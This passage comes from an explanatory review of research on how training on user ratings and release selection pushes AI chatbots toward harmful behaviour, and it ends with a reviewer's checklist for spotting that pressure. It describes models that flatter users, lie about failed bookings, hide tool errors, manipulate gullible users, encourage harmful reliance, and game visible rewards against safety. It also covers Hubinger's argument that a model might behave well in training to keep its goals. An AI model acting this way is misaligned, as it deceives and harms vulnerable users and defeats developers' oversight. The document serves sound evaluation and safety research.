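3. Every chatbot reply in the top ten became a good example, and every reply in the bottom ten a bad one.
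4. KTO updated the model on these examples, and the next round began.

The horizon was therefore one or two replies. In a two-turn conversation, the second rating also counted toward the first reply's reward. One appendix describes adding up the ratings instead of averaging them, which would also have rewarded the chatbot for keeping users talking.

| Setting | Average rating before training | After training |
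|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking assistance | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Action advice | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Political questions | 6.76 | 9.62 |

The chatbots earned these ratings largely through harmful replies, which appeared within a few rounds. One encouraged a chef in recovery to take heroin before a critic's visit. Another said it had booked a restaurant when the booking had failed. Three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

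In therapy talk and political questions, training only pushes the model to please the user, because there is no later rating to influence. The false booking is also a short-horizon effect, because the conversation ends before the user arrives at the restaurant. Training over a horizon that included that evening would have penalized the lie.

Action advice comes closer to rewarding a change in the user. Telling a transplant patient that skipping a dose is fine makes the patient more likely to skip it, and training credits that reply for the patient's good mood afterwards. But the change happens within one conversation, in a simulator built so that harmful actions always turn out well. The experiment also doesn't separate this credit from the approval the reply earned on its own.

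Williams and colleagues call all this *feedback gaming*, not tampering, because the chatbot exploits flaws in how users rate without changing the users' standards. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training was too unstable to produce much more harm than with one or two turns. The study therefore doesn't show what effect a longer horizon would have.

### Finding the users who reward bad advice

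People who talk to a chatbot about an addiction are unlikely to all reward it for encouraging the addiction. In a further therapy experiment, only some users were *gameable*, meaning that the chatbot could win their approval by harmful means, and the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot could read notes about each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

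| Model | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained with gameable users only | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 |

When all the users in training were gameable, the chatbot learned to give everyone the same bad advice, which other users disliked. When 2% were gameable, its ratings from both groups rose because it learned to treat them differently. The researchers tested it with two versions of a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff, one independent and one gullible. The chatbot offered to help the independent owner find the causes of his anger, but told the gullible one that his staff were weak and that he should yell more often.

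The selection step may help explain how so few users had this effect, because choosing the extremes can give a small group far more weight than its share of users. In a round of 160 conversations, about three (2%) would be with gameable users. At first, these users gave low ratings to sensible advice, so their conversations were likely to be among the ten bad examples. Once the chatbot pleased them, their three conversations could make up almost a third of the good examples.

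The chatbot also learned to use a cue unrelated to gullibility. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of gameable and other users, it learned to target people whose notes mentioned red things and spare those who liked blue. It learned this cue faster than the original one, perhaps because the word "gullible" initially made it more careful. Targeting was less precise when the two groups' opening messages barely differed or were identical, with harmful behavior in about 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of the others.

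These results come entirely from simulated users. Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter as long as at least a small share of real users rate this way. The model must also be able to recognise those users, and enough of them must leave ratings. The simulation scored every conversation, whereas real users rate few of their conversations.

### Safety data and filters

Mixing in standard safety data did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. But it did make the therapy chatbot look safer on one sycophancy test, where the version trained with safety data scored 0.06 and the original model scored 0.14 (lower is better). A developer relying on that test would have concluded that training on user ratings had improved the model.

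Filtering worked better. GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it flagged as harmful before KTO training. The researchers tried four versions: a plain question about harm, a written set of principles, a five-point scale, and a version that used the removed conversations as bad examples. These often reduced harm, but none was consistently best.

In booking assistance, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a film festival pass but was worried about reading subtitles. After the booking tool failed, the chatbot agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a short film or a trailer first, without mentioning the error. The filter often missed this behavior, although its instructions explained that users couldn't see errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

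The filter removed most of the seriously harmful examples from therapy conversations and political questions, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

### When safety training protects a model

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens later found, in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), that prior safety training can counteract this pressure, but only in some settings. They trained 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on versions of therapy talk, action advice and political questions, with half the simulated users gameable. They then measured how much more harmful each model's replies were to gameable users than to the others.

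The study used GRPO with five replies to each prompt and scored each reply by itself. Replies got no credit for a user's later behaviour, so the study concerns only the pressure to please. Larger models exploited gameable users less in therapy talk (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more in action advice (+0.81) and political questions (+0.72).

To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed action advice step by step to resemble therapy talk. Telling the model it was a therapist alone removed the positive correlation. Adding notes about the user's vulnerability had an unreliable effect. The correlation approached the one in therapy talk only when the two groups also wrote in the same style. Larger models seem to respond more to explicit reasons for caution, but they are also better at detecting when someone's tone invites agreement.

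Two base models without chat or safety training were as exploitative in therapy conversations as the smallest chat models. Chat models the same size as these base models showed little or no exploitation, which suggests that safety training, and not size alone, protected against it.

Safety training can make harmful replies too rare for GRPO to reinforce. In this study, each model wrote about 1,500 replies to gameable users during training. A model that gave harmful encouragement 1% of the time at the start would produce about 15 such replies for training to reinforce, while a model that did so 0.01% of the time would probably produce none. However, a low starting rate did not always prevent exploitation. Three sizes of the Qwen1.5 model all began with no measurable exploitation. The 4-billion-parameter model stayed that way for half of training, then became more exploitative than the two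 smallest models.

Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that off-policy training could bypass this protection by supplying harmful replies that the model would rarely write. They did not test this, because they trained only with GRPO. The contrast with the earlier study does not settle the question either, because Williams and colleagues also collected fresh conversations from the current model. GRPO and KTO differ in how examples are picked. For KTO, Williams and colleagues took the extremes from 160 different prompts, so one rare harmful success could enter training directly.

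Replies could sometimes please the simulated users without being harmful. Among replies to gameable users, harmfulness explained 65% of the variation in ratings on political questions, 29% in action advice and only 5% in therapy talk. Asking the user questions raised ratings in both advice settings. Human annotators largely agreed with the language model's judgments of harm. The researchers compared the simulated users' ratings only with those of another language model, and the two sets of ratings agreed poorly.

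### Competing for an audience

Approval can also come from an audience that compares messages. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and an audience of 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The simplest method trained the model to imitate the winning message. A second, called text feedback, also trained it to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages.

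The table gives the results for text feedback. The win rate is how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's, so 50% means no improvement. GPT-4o judged whether messages were harmful.

| Task and model | Win rate | Harmful behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
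| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Both models also produced more populist rhetoric in election messages and more encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts. The false claims were often small. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't specify a material, and one post raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80.

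The paper's headline figures sound more dramatic than the underlying results. The 188.6% increase in disinformation is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, while Llama's disinformation fell. The abstract also pairs gains and harms from different runs. It reports a 14.0% rise in deception alongside a 6.3% gain in sales, but the sales gain comes from Llama trained on winning messages and the rise in deception comes from Llama trained with text feedback. Deception rose by 5.7% in the run that produced the 6.3% gain.

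El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This is very close to the simulated win rate, but it confirms only the gain in approval. The main results compare trained models with untrained ones, not with models fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages, so fine-tuning itself may have caused some of the rise in false claims.

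Each audience judged one pair of messages and made no later choices that the model could influence, so the study is evidence only of pressure to please the audience. Its effects are much smaller than those Williams and colleagues found with simulated users who directly rewarded harmful encouragement.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The clearest case from a deployed product is the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the sycophancy, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

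OpenAI believes the update's new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

A made-up example shows how this can happen without anyone altering the main signal. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If the two signals are weighted equally, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering reply wins whenever the main signal has less than two-thirds of the weight.

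OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with and without the thumbs reward, so the size of the reward's effect is unknown. The update also changed how the model used memory, and OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI describes a training process that scores the model's responses to a prompt, which pushes the model to make each response pleasing in itself. Nothing in OpenAI's description shows that training rewarded a response for changing what the user would approve of weeks later.

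### How people rated conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the exchanges might leave people less able to see the world accurately or act on their own values. They looked for three kinds of *disempowerment potential*: Claude confirming a false belief, a user handing over a moral judgement, and a user handing over a personal decision, such as what to write to a partner.

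Severe cases were rare. The most common severe kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

The researchers also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of thumbs-up ratings was higher than average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms, and for those in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Conversations with signs that a user had acted against their own values were rated well below average, often because the user had come back to express regret.

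Training directly on these ratings could therefore reward Claude for confirming false beliefs. But the evidence is indirect, because users rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. People who come for reassurance may also be more generous raters, although the pattern held across subjects.

Sharma and colleagues then tested a preference model, a reward model trained on people's preferences. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to select the best. Selecting from more replies did not substantially change the share of selected replies that were disempowering. This preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, did not show the strong bias that the raw ratings suggest, but it did not reliably protect against disempowering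 replies either. The prompts were artificial and the model that graded the replies was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small bias.

Many of the conversations that distorted a user's beliefs escalated as the user sought confirmation, received it and built on it. This shows that a user's beliefs can shift during a long conversation, but not that training had rewarded Claude for shifting them. The study did not follow people from one conversation to the next, so it can't show whether Claude changed what they later approved of. Disempowerment potential in the rated conversations rose during 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether this was because the models, the users or the kinds of people leaving ratings had changed.

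### Later uses of live ratings

Meta has since given a more detailed account of what goes wrong with live ratings. For the company's character chatbots, Nie and colleagues trained one model to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up and another to predict whether they would continue the conversation. Both predictions agreed well with the team's main preference model, but the team decided against using either as a direct reward in online reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

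- Users often ignored a useful clarifying question and gave the thumbs-up to the final answer, so the prediction favoured long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-up ratings clustered at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict ratings from the type of conversation without judging the reply.
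- The predictions depended too much on how satisfied the user already seemed before the latest reply.

Users' ratings favor flattery, so training on them pushes a model to please users. Whether training also pushes the model to improve the user's mood before a rated reply depends on the algorithm. When training compares several replies to the same conversation, an earlier good mood raises all their scores and mostly cancels out. If training also credited each reply for the scores of later replies, it would reward putting the user in a good mood first. This is an inference from the training design, and Meta did not test it.

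Meta still uses the predictions to help rank sampled replies, and the highest-ranked become training examples. This limits how far the model can exploit the predictions, because it learns from these examples and does not keep searching for higher scores. But the training still favours replies that users are likely to reward.

OpenAI proposed a different remedy in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the GPT-4o update. It attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. As with clickbait, a longer horizon could discourage flattery that people come to regret, but it could also reward the model for changing the user.

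Suppose a lonely user scores their satisfaction with a chatbot's reply today and again next month. A frank reply would score 6 today and 7 next month. Flattery would score 8 today but 4 next month, once the user saw through it. A reply that encouraged the user to rely on the chatbot instead of friends would score 7 today and 9 next month. Training on today's score alone would select flattery, while training on the sum of both scores would select the reply that encourages reliance, which totals 16 against 13 for frankness and 12 for flattery.

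## Checking a training setup, and what a clean result leaves open

A reviewer needs to know more than the algorithm's name and discount factor, because pressure on the policy can also come from how developers collect data and choose between finished models. The review has to cover the whole process, from a single output to the release decision. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposed a standard document for recording the design choices behind reinforcement-learning systems, including the horizon.

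| Step | Result that points to pressure |
|---|---|
| 1. List the variables that the system's outputs can affect | None yet, but a missing variable can hide a path in step 2 |
| 2. Mark which of them reach the score within the horizon | A path to the score through something the system should leave alone |
| 3. Mark every outer loop that selects models | A selection score that a candidate's own earlier outputs can change |
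| 4. Build a small test with one intended and one unintended way to improve | Training makes the unintended way more common |
| 5. Change one factor at a time | The unintended behaviour rises or falls with that factor |
| 6. Compare with a control whose feedback the system can't alter | The behaviour is more common than in the control |
| 7. Intervene on the suspect variable | Training stops favouring the behaviour when the variable can't change |

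The first three steps need only an accurate description of the system, and they show which variables training could push the policy to manipulate. The other four are experiments that show whether the policy learns to manipulate them under the chosen algorithm.

### A chat assistant with memory

Suppose a company runs a chat assistant that keeps notes on each user between conversations. Two versions serve separate, randomly chosen groups of users. Every week the company retrains each version on its own group's ratings, crediting a reply only with the rating it received. After 30 days the company releases the version that kept more of its users and starts both of the next month's versions from its parameters.

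| Variable that a reply can change | Can it affect that reply's rating? | Can it affect 30-day retention? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's impression of the reply | Yes | Yes |
| The notes saved for later conversations | No | Yes |
| The user's standards for later replies | No | Yes |
| The user's reliance on the assistant | No | Yes |
| The ratings in next week's training data | No | Yes |

Weekly training doesn't reward a reply for making the user more reliant on the assistant. Repeating the training doesn't change this, because each update treats that week's ratings as fixed. However, the release decision compares how each version does with users it has had a month to influence.

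Some invented numbers show how the two loops can conflict. When users ask about a quarrel with a friend, a balanced reply gets an average rating of 4.3 out of 5. A reply that tells them to bring such problems to the assistant instead of their friends gets 4.1, so weekly training makes it rarer. By chance, version A gives this second reply in 5% of such conversations and version B in 10%. If B keeps 62% of its users and A keeps 60%, the company releases B, and both new versions start as copies of B, at 10%. Weekly training then lowers the rate until the next comparison. The long-run rate depends on how much the second reply lowers ratings and raises retention, and on how often each loop runs.

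The reviewer should also ask whether weekly training ever pools the two groups' ratings. If it does, the ratings for replies typical of B come mostly from users whom B has already influenced. If those users now rate more generously, training credits B's replies for the higher ratings, even though it scores one reply at a time. A similar correlation led Q-learning to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma test.

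### A small test with two ways to improve

The company can build a simple simulator, like the unit tests by Krueger and colleagues, in which the assistant can improve retention either as intended, by learning what kind of help suits each user, or by encouraging reliance. The second way should be easy to find and count. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models by planting hidden solutions and logic bugs in games such as Wordle and Tower of Hanoi, so that researchers can verify each time a model uses one.

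The test has to include training. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which describes the training of coding agents, points out that a model trained with a policy gradient looks up published solutions more and more often because the shortcut earns reward, whereas a fixed model does not. Developers can correct an inflated test score by tightening the test, but they have to retrain a policy that has learned the shortcut.

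The following results are invented. At the start, 5% of the assistant's replies encourage reliance and 20% of simulated users consult nobody else about personal problems. Each row gives the average over 30 runs after six simulated months, and runs of the same kind differ by about two percentage points.

| Weekly training | What decides the release | Replies encouraging reliance | Users who consult nobody else |
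|---|---|---|---|
| None | No new releases | 5% | 27% |
| One reply at a time | Another run's retention figures | 3% | 26% |
| One reply at a time | Its own users' retention | 14% | 38% |
| Fixed ratings from paid annotators | Its own users' retention | 13% | 37% |
| Each reply also credited with later ratings | Another run's retention figures | 11% | 35% |

The second row is the control. Its releases depend on retention figures from an unrelated run, so no version can improve its chance of release by influencing its users. Sole reliance still rises from 20% to 26%, because people get used to a helpful assistant. In the third row, the company's actual setup, it reaches 38%, so selection accounts for the extra 12 points. Someone who compared only the figures from before and after training would have attributed all 18 points to training.

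The other rows help locate the source. Changing the data source, as in the fourth row, makes little difference because the release decision still uses live retention. Decoupling the ratings, by asking users about replies they didn't receive, should make little difference for the same reason. The fifth row shows that a longer horizon would create pressure even without selection by retention. The company could also shorten the selection interval from 30 days to seven. If reliance rose further, that would be more evidence that the release rule is responsible.

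### Choosing the control

A control should keep everything except the link between behaviour and feedback. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) uses a *yoked* control, a twin model that receives the first model's rewards regardless of its own answers. Both models also received a small penalty of 0.2 for one of the possible opening answers. The yoked copies learned to avoid it, giving one particular penalty-avoiding sequence of answers in 2,369 episodes, compared with 23 for the copies that controlled their rewards. A control model can therefore change its behaviour in response to any penalty that remains, such as one on long replies, so both arms of a comparison need the same penalties.

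Another option is to remove the unintended route. *Steering RL Training* compares models trained in an environment that has a loophole to a baseline trained in the same kind of environment without one. The secure-reward agent in REALab served a similar purpose because it had nothing to gain by tampering.

A placebo can also show that a reviewer's explanation of an improvement is wrong. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) tested whether language-model agents do better when training also asks them for predictions. Adding prediction accuracy to the reward in the standard way cut task success to under 1%, though modified versions of that reward left it between about 28% and 53%. Training on the correct predictions through a separate loss raised success from 42.9% to 68.6% in one matched pair of runs. But a placebo with shuffled predictions reached 81.4%, so the accuracy of the predictions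 can't explain the gain.

### Intervening on the suspect variable

In the simulator, the company can repeat the third row's training with every user's reliance frozen at its starting level. If replies encouraging reliance fall from 14% to about 3%, selection favoured them for their effect on reliance. If they stay at 14%, selection must favour them for another reason, perhaps because users find them friendly. The company can't freeze real people's reliance, but it could test the path through memory by hiding the saved notes from the assistant for a random group of users.

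A reviewer can also intervene on what a trained model believes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes will be rewarded by its *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Describing only the grader would have left the result ambiguous, because a model might infer that users want whatever the grader rewards.

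Both copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The copies came from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3, without safety training. At an earlier checkpoint, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 40% of the time, and the other copy did so 24% of the time. At a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a separate experiment on coding style, training gpt-oss-120b to exploit its tests raised the corresponding gap from 33 to 86 points.

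This method can distinguish a policy that follows the grader from one that follows the developers. The two behave identically during training when the grader rewards what the developers intended. The results apply only to the kinds of task tested, since a model may respond to graders in coding work but not in ordinary conversation.

### Behaviour that training did not reward

Even if every check on the assistant finds no problem, it may still encourage reliance because, as Krueger and colleagues note, removing an incentive for a behaviour doesn't prohibit it.

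Some manipulative behavior may remain from a model's earlier training. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on tasks where they also graded their own work. When the grades set the reward, the models inflated them without becoming more accurate. Separating the grades from the reward reduced the inflation, but the models could still be significantly overconfident.

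A policy can also carry a habit from one setting to another. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* used 8,993 invented tasks whose prompts explain how the reward works. Fine-tuning on hacks that would do minor harm greatly increased successful hacking on more serious tasks. A company that reviews only its weekly ratings would miss a habit the assistant learned earlier from coding exercises.

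We know less about how far such habits spread. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found that two large models trained on hackable coding tasks also hacked in new environments, but didn't become broadly harmful. It contrasts this with a 2025 study at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and co-authors, in which similar training led to sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. The Anthropic models had also learned from documents about reward hacking, so the two studies differ in more than one way.

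Language models can respond to a reward they see in a prompt, even if nobody is training them on it. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt mentions a grader that rewards even ones. The o3 checkpoint returns 4. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Is Enough* that a form of reinforcement learning can take place within a language model's context while the model is in use. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that GPT-4o began to exploit badly specified tasks after repeatedly reflecting on its attempts, with no further training.

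Memory could give the assistant such a reward to follow. If its notes record that a user gave a thumbs-up whenever it agreed with them, it may agree more often in later conversations, even if weekly training never rewarded saving that note.

### When a policy learns to follow a visible reward

In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) tested how a habit of following a displayed reward can override a model's safety training. The details and figures that follow are second-hand, taken from an AI-generated podcast about the paper, *Why Letting an AI Watch Its Own Scoreboard Can Quietly Overwrite Its Safety* (2026).

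The experiments use a set of invented workplace decisions called MoneyWorld. The model reads about a task and picks an action from a menu. Each action earns some money, which training rewards, and has a true quality, which training ignores. The actions that earn the most have low quality. One group of models sees a dashboard showing what pays, a second sees no dashboard, and a third sees a random one.

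In the first version, the action descriptions already reveal which action earns the most. All three groups learned to choose it, and average quality fell from about 8.5 to 3. Showing the dashboard made no measurable difference, and changing the displayed balance afterwards had no effect. The dashboard gave the models no information that could help them earn more, so training didn't reward reading it.

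The second version changes which style of action it rewards from one episode to the next, and only the dashboard shows the current style. The matching action gets a reward of about 14, an honest action about 4, and a random guess among the others under 3, so honesty is the best choice without the dashboard. Models trained with a visible dashboard chose the matching action in 97–100% of new cases, and switched actions when the researchers changed the display. When the dashboard was hidden, the rate fell to about 10%. The other two groups stayed honest.

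The researchers then tested the models on safety decisions in areas that had not appeared in training, such as healthcare and hiring. Models that had learned to use the dashboard always took an unsafe action when the dashboard showed that it would be rewarded, and always took the safe one when the dashboard was hidden. For example, one model marked a healthcare case as low priority that it should have sent for review. Training had rewarded the models for matching the dashboard, and they kept matching it in these new areas, even though no update had rewarded an unsafe healthcare decision.

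In a further test, the safe action still paid its normal amount, but one unsafe action paid about three times as much. Models with the earlier money training became unsafe in all three runs when the dashboard showed this, and stayed safe in all three when it didn't. According to the podcast, each run either converged on the higher-paying action or never found it, which suggests that the models were trained further on these decisions. That makes the result weaker evidence of generalisation.

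The near-perfect figures also come from an artificial training method that scores every available action, including those the model didn't choose. When training scored only the chosen action, transfer to new areas outside safety fell to 77–83%. All the decisions were single-step and multiple-choice, so the size of the effect in agents that work over many steps is unknown.

Hiding the dashboard stopped the unsafe choices, but they returned when it became visible again. A clean test without a displayed reward therefore can't show how a model will behave when it sees one. The reviewer should test the chat assistant both with and without its saved notes, and with any ratings or retention figures it might see in use.

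### How a policy might come to plan beyond its episode

An *episode* is the stretch of actions that share a reward. In the assistant's weekly training, each reply is one episode. A policy trained one episode at a time could still choose actions for their effects on later episodes, and researchers have proposed several ways this might happen.

- *Imitation.* Language models learn from text by people who have long-term plans. A model asked to act as a company's founder might imitate the founder's planning as well.
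- *Simplicity.* "Keep users satisfied" is a simpler goal than "keep users satisfied until this reply has its rating". If training favours simpler goals, it may produce the first.
- *Foresight in the score.* A programmer might rate each new feature by how many customers it will bring. A coding model can then score well by predicting future customer numbers and writing features that increase them. This is close to Ngo's objection to far-sighted approval.
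- *Cooperation between copies.* Today's model might help tomorrow's because it expects that yesterday's model, which reasons in the same way, did the same. Training would usually select against this if it lowered today's reward.
- *Self-preservation.* Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has argued that a model with the wrong goal might behave well in training so that updates don't change that goal. This only makes sense for a model that plans beyond the episode. Such planning would raise its current reward, so even one-episode training could favour it. The argument assumes that training can extend the model's horizon more easily than it can correct the goal.

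Selection between models is another route, and the only one of these that Krueger and colleagues' experiments support. Developers' tuning could also act as a weak outer loop, though it may involve too few comparisons to have this effect. People disagree about whether such selection would produce a policy that predicts later consequences and plans for them, or just a collection of habits that did well in the past. Either could pass the assistant's retention test, but a planning policy could adapt sooner when circumstances change.

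Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a policy that aims to be the one developers deploy, even if it must give up reward in training. The assistant's release rule would favour such a policy over one that aims only for good ratings. *Fitness-Seekers* also warns that training against signs of misaligned goals could select for goals that are harder to notice. The company would risk this if it kept retraining the assistant until it passed the review, because the review would then be another outer loop. It could reduce the risk by keeping some tests out of development.

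These arguments are mostly about what could happen, and they don't establish how likely it is. They still limit what a reviewer can infer from good behaviour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to very different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

### When a weak model hides an incentive

A clean test can also miss pressure that exists. In the news recommender simulation, population-based training caused extra shift only in recommenders with over 60% accuracy. A reviewer who tested only less accurate recommenders would have found nothing wrong with the algorithm.

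The model may also never try the unintended behaviour. Prime Intellect, an AI company, trained models on instruction-following tasks with hidden rewards for certain keywords, and found that how often a hack appears before training can predict whether it emerges. The MoneyWorld experiments nearly produced a false negative this way. According to the podcast, one 4-billion-parameter model showed no effect until the researchers made its choices more random.

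*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi et al., 2026) reports that training on an exploitable reward strengthens a precursor of hacking before the hacking is visible in the model's behaviour. The paper proposes the precursor as a possible early warning.

A company choosing between released versions faces a statistical form of this problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a habit adds 0.3 percentage points to a retention rate of about 60%, and each version serves 10,000 users. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.7 points between the groups, so one comparison can't reliably detect the habit's effect. But the version with the habit would still have the higher retention rate about two-thirds of the time, and over many releases that advantage could add up. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level,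 the company would need about 420,000 users in each group.

The reviewer can make a false negative less likely by testing larger models, running more rounds of selection, and starting some runs with the unwanted habit already present. The MONA paper started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training removed the habit. If the assistant starts with 20% of its replies encouraging reliance and training brings this down to the control's 3%, a lack of exploration can't explain the result. The reviewer should try several starting rates, because some training setups remove a habit when it is rare but reinforce it when it is common. Decoupled approval can do this when an action raises only its own score.
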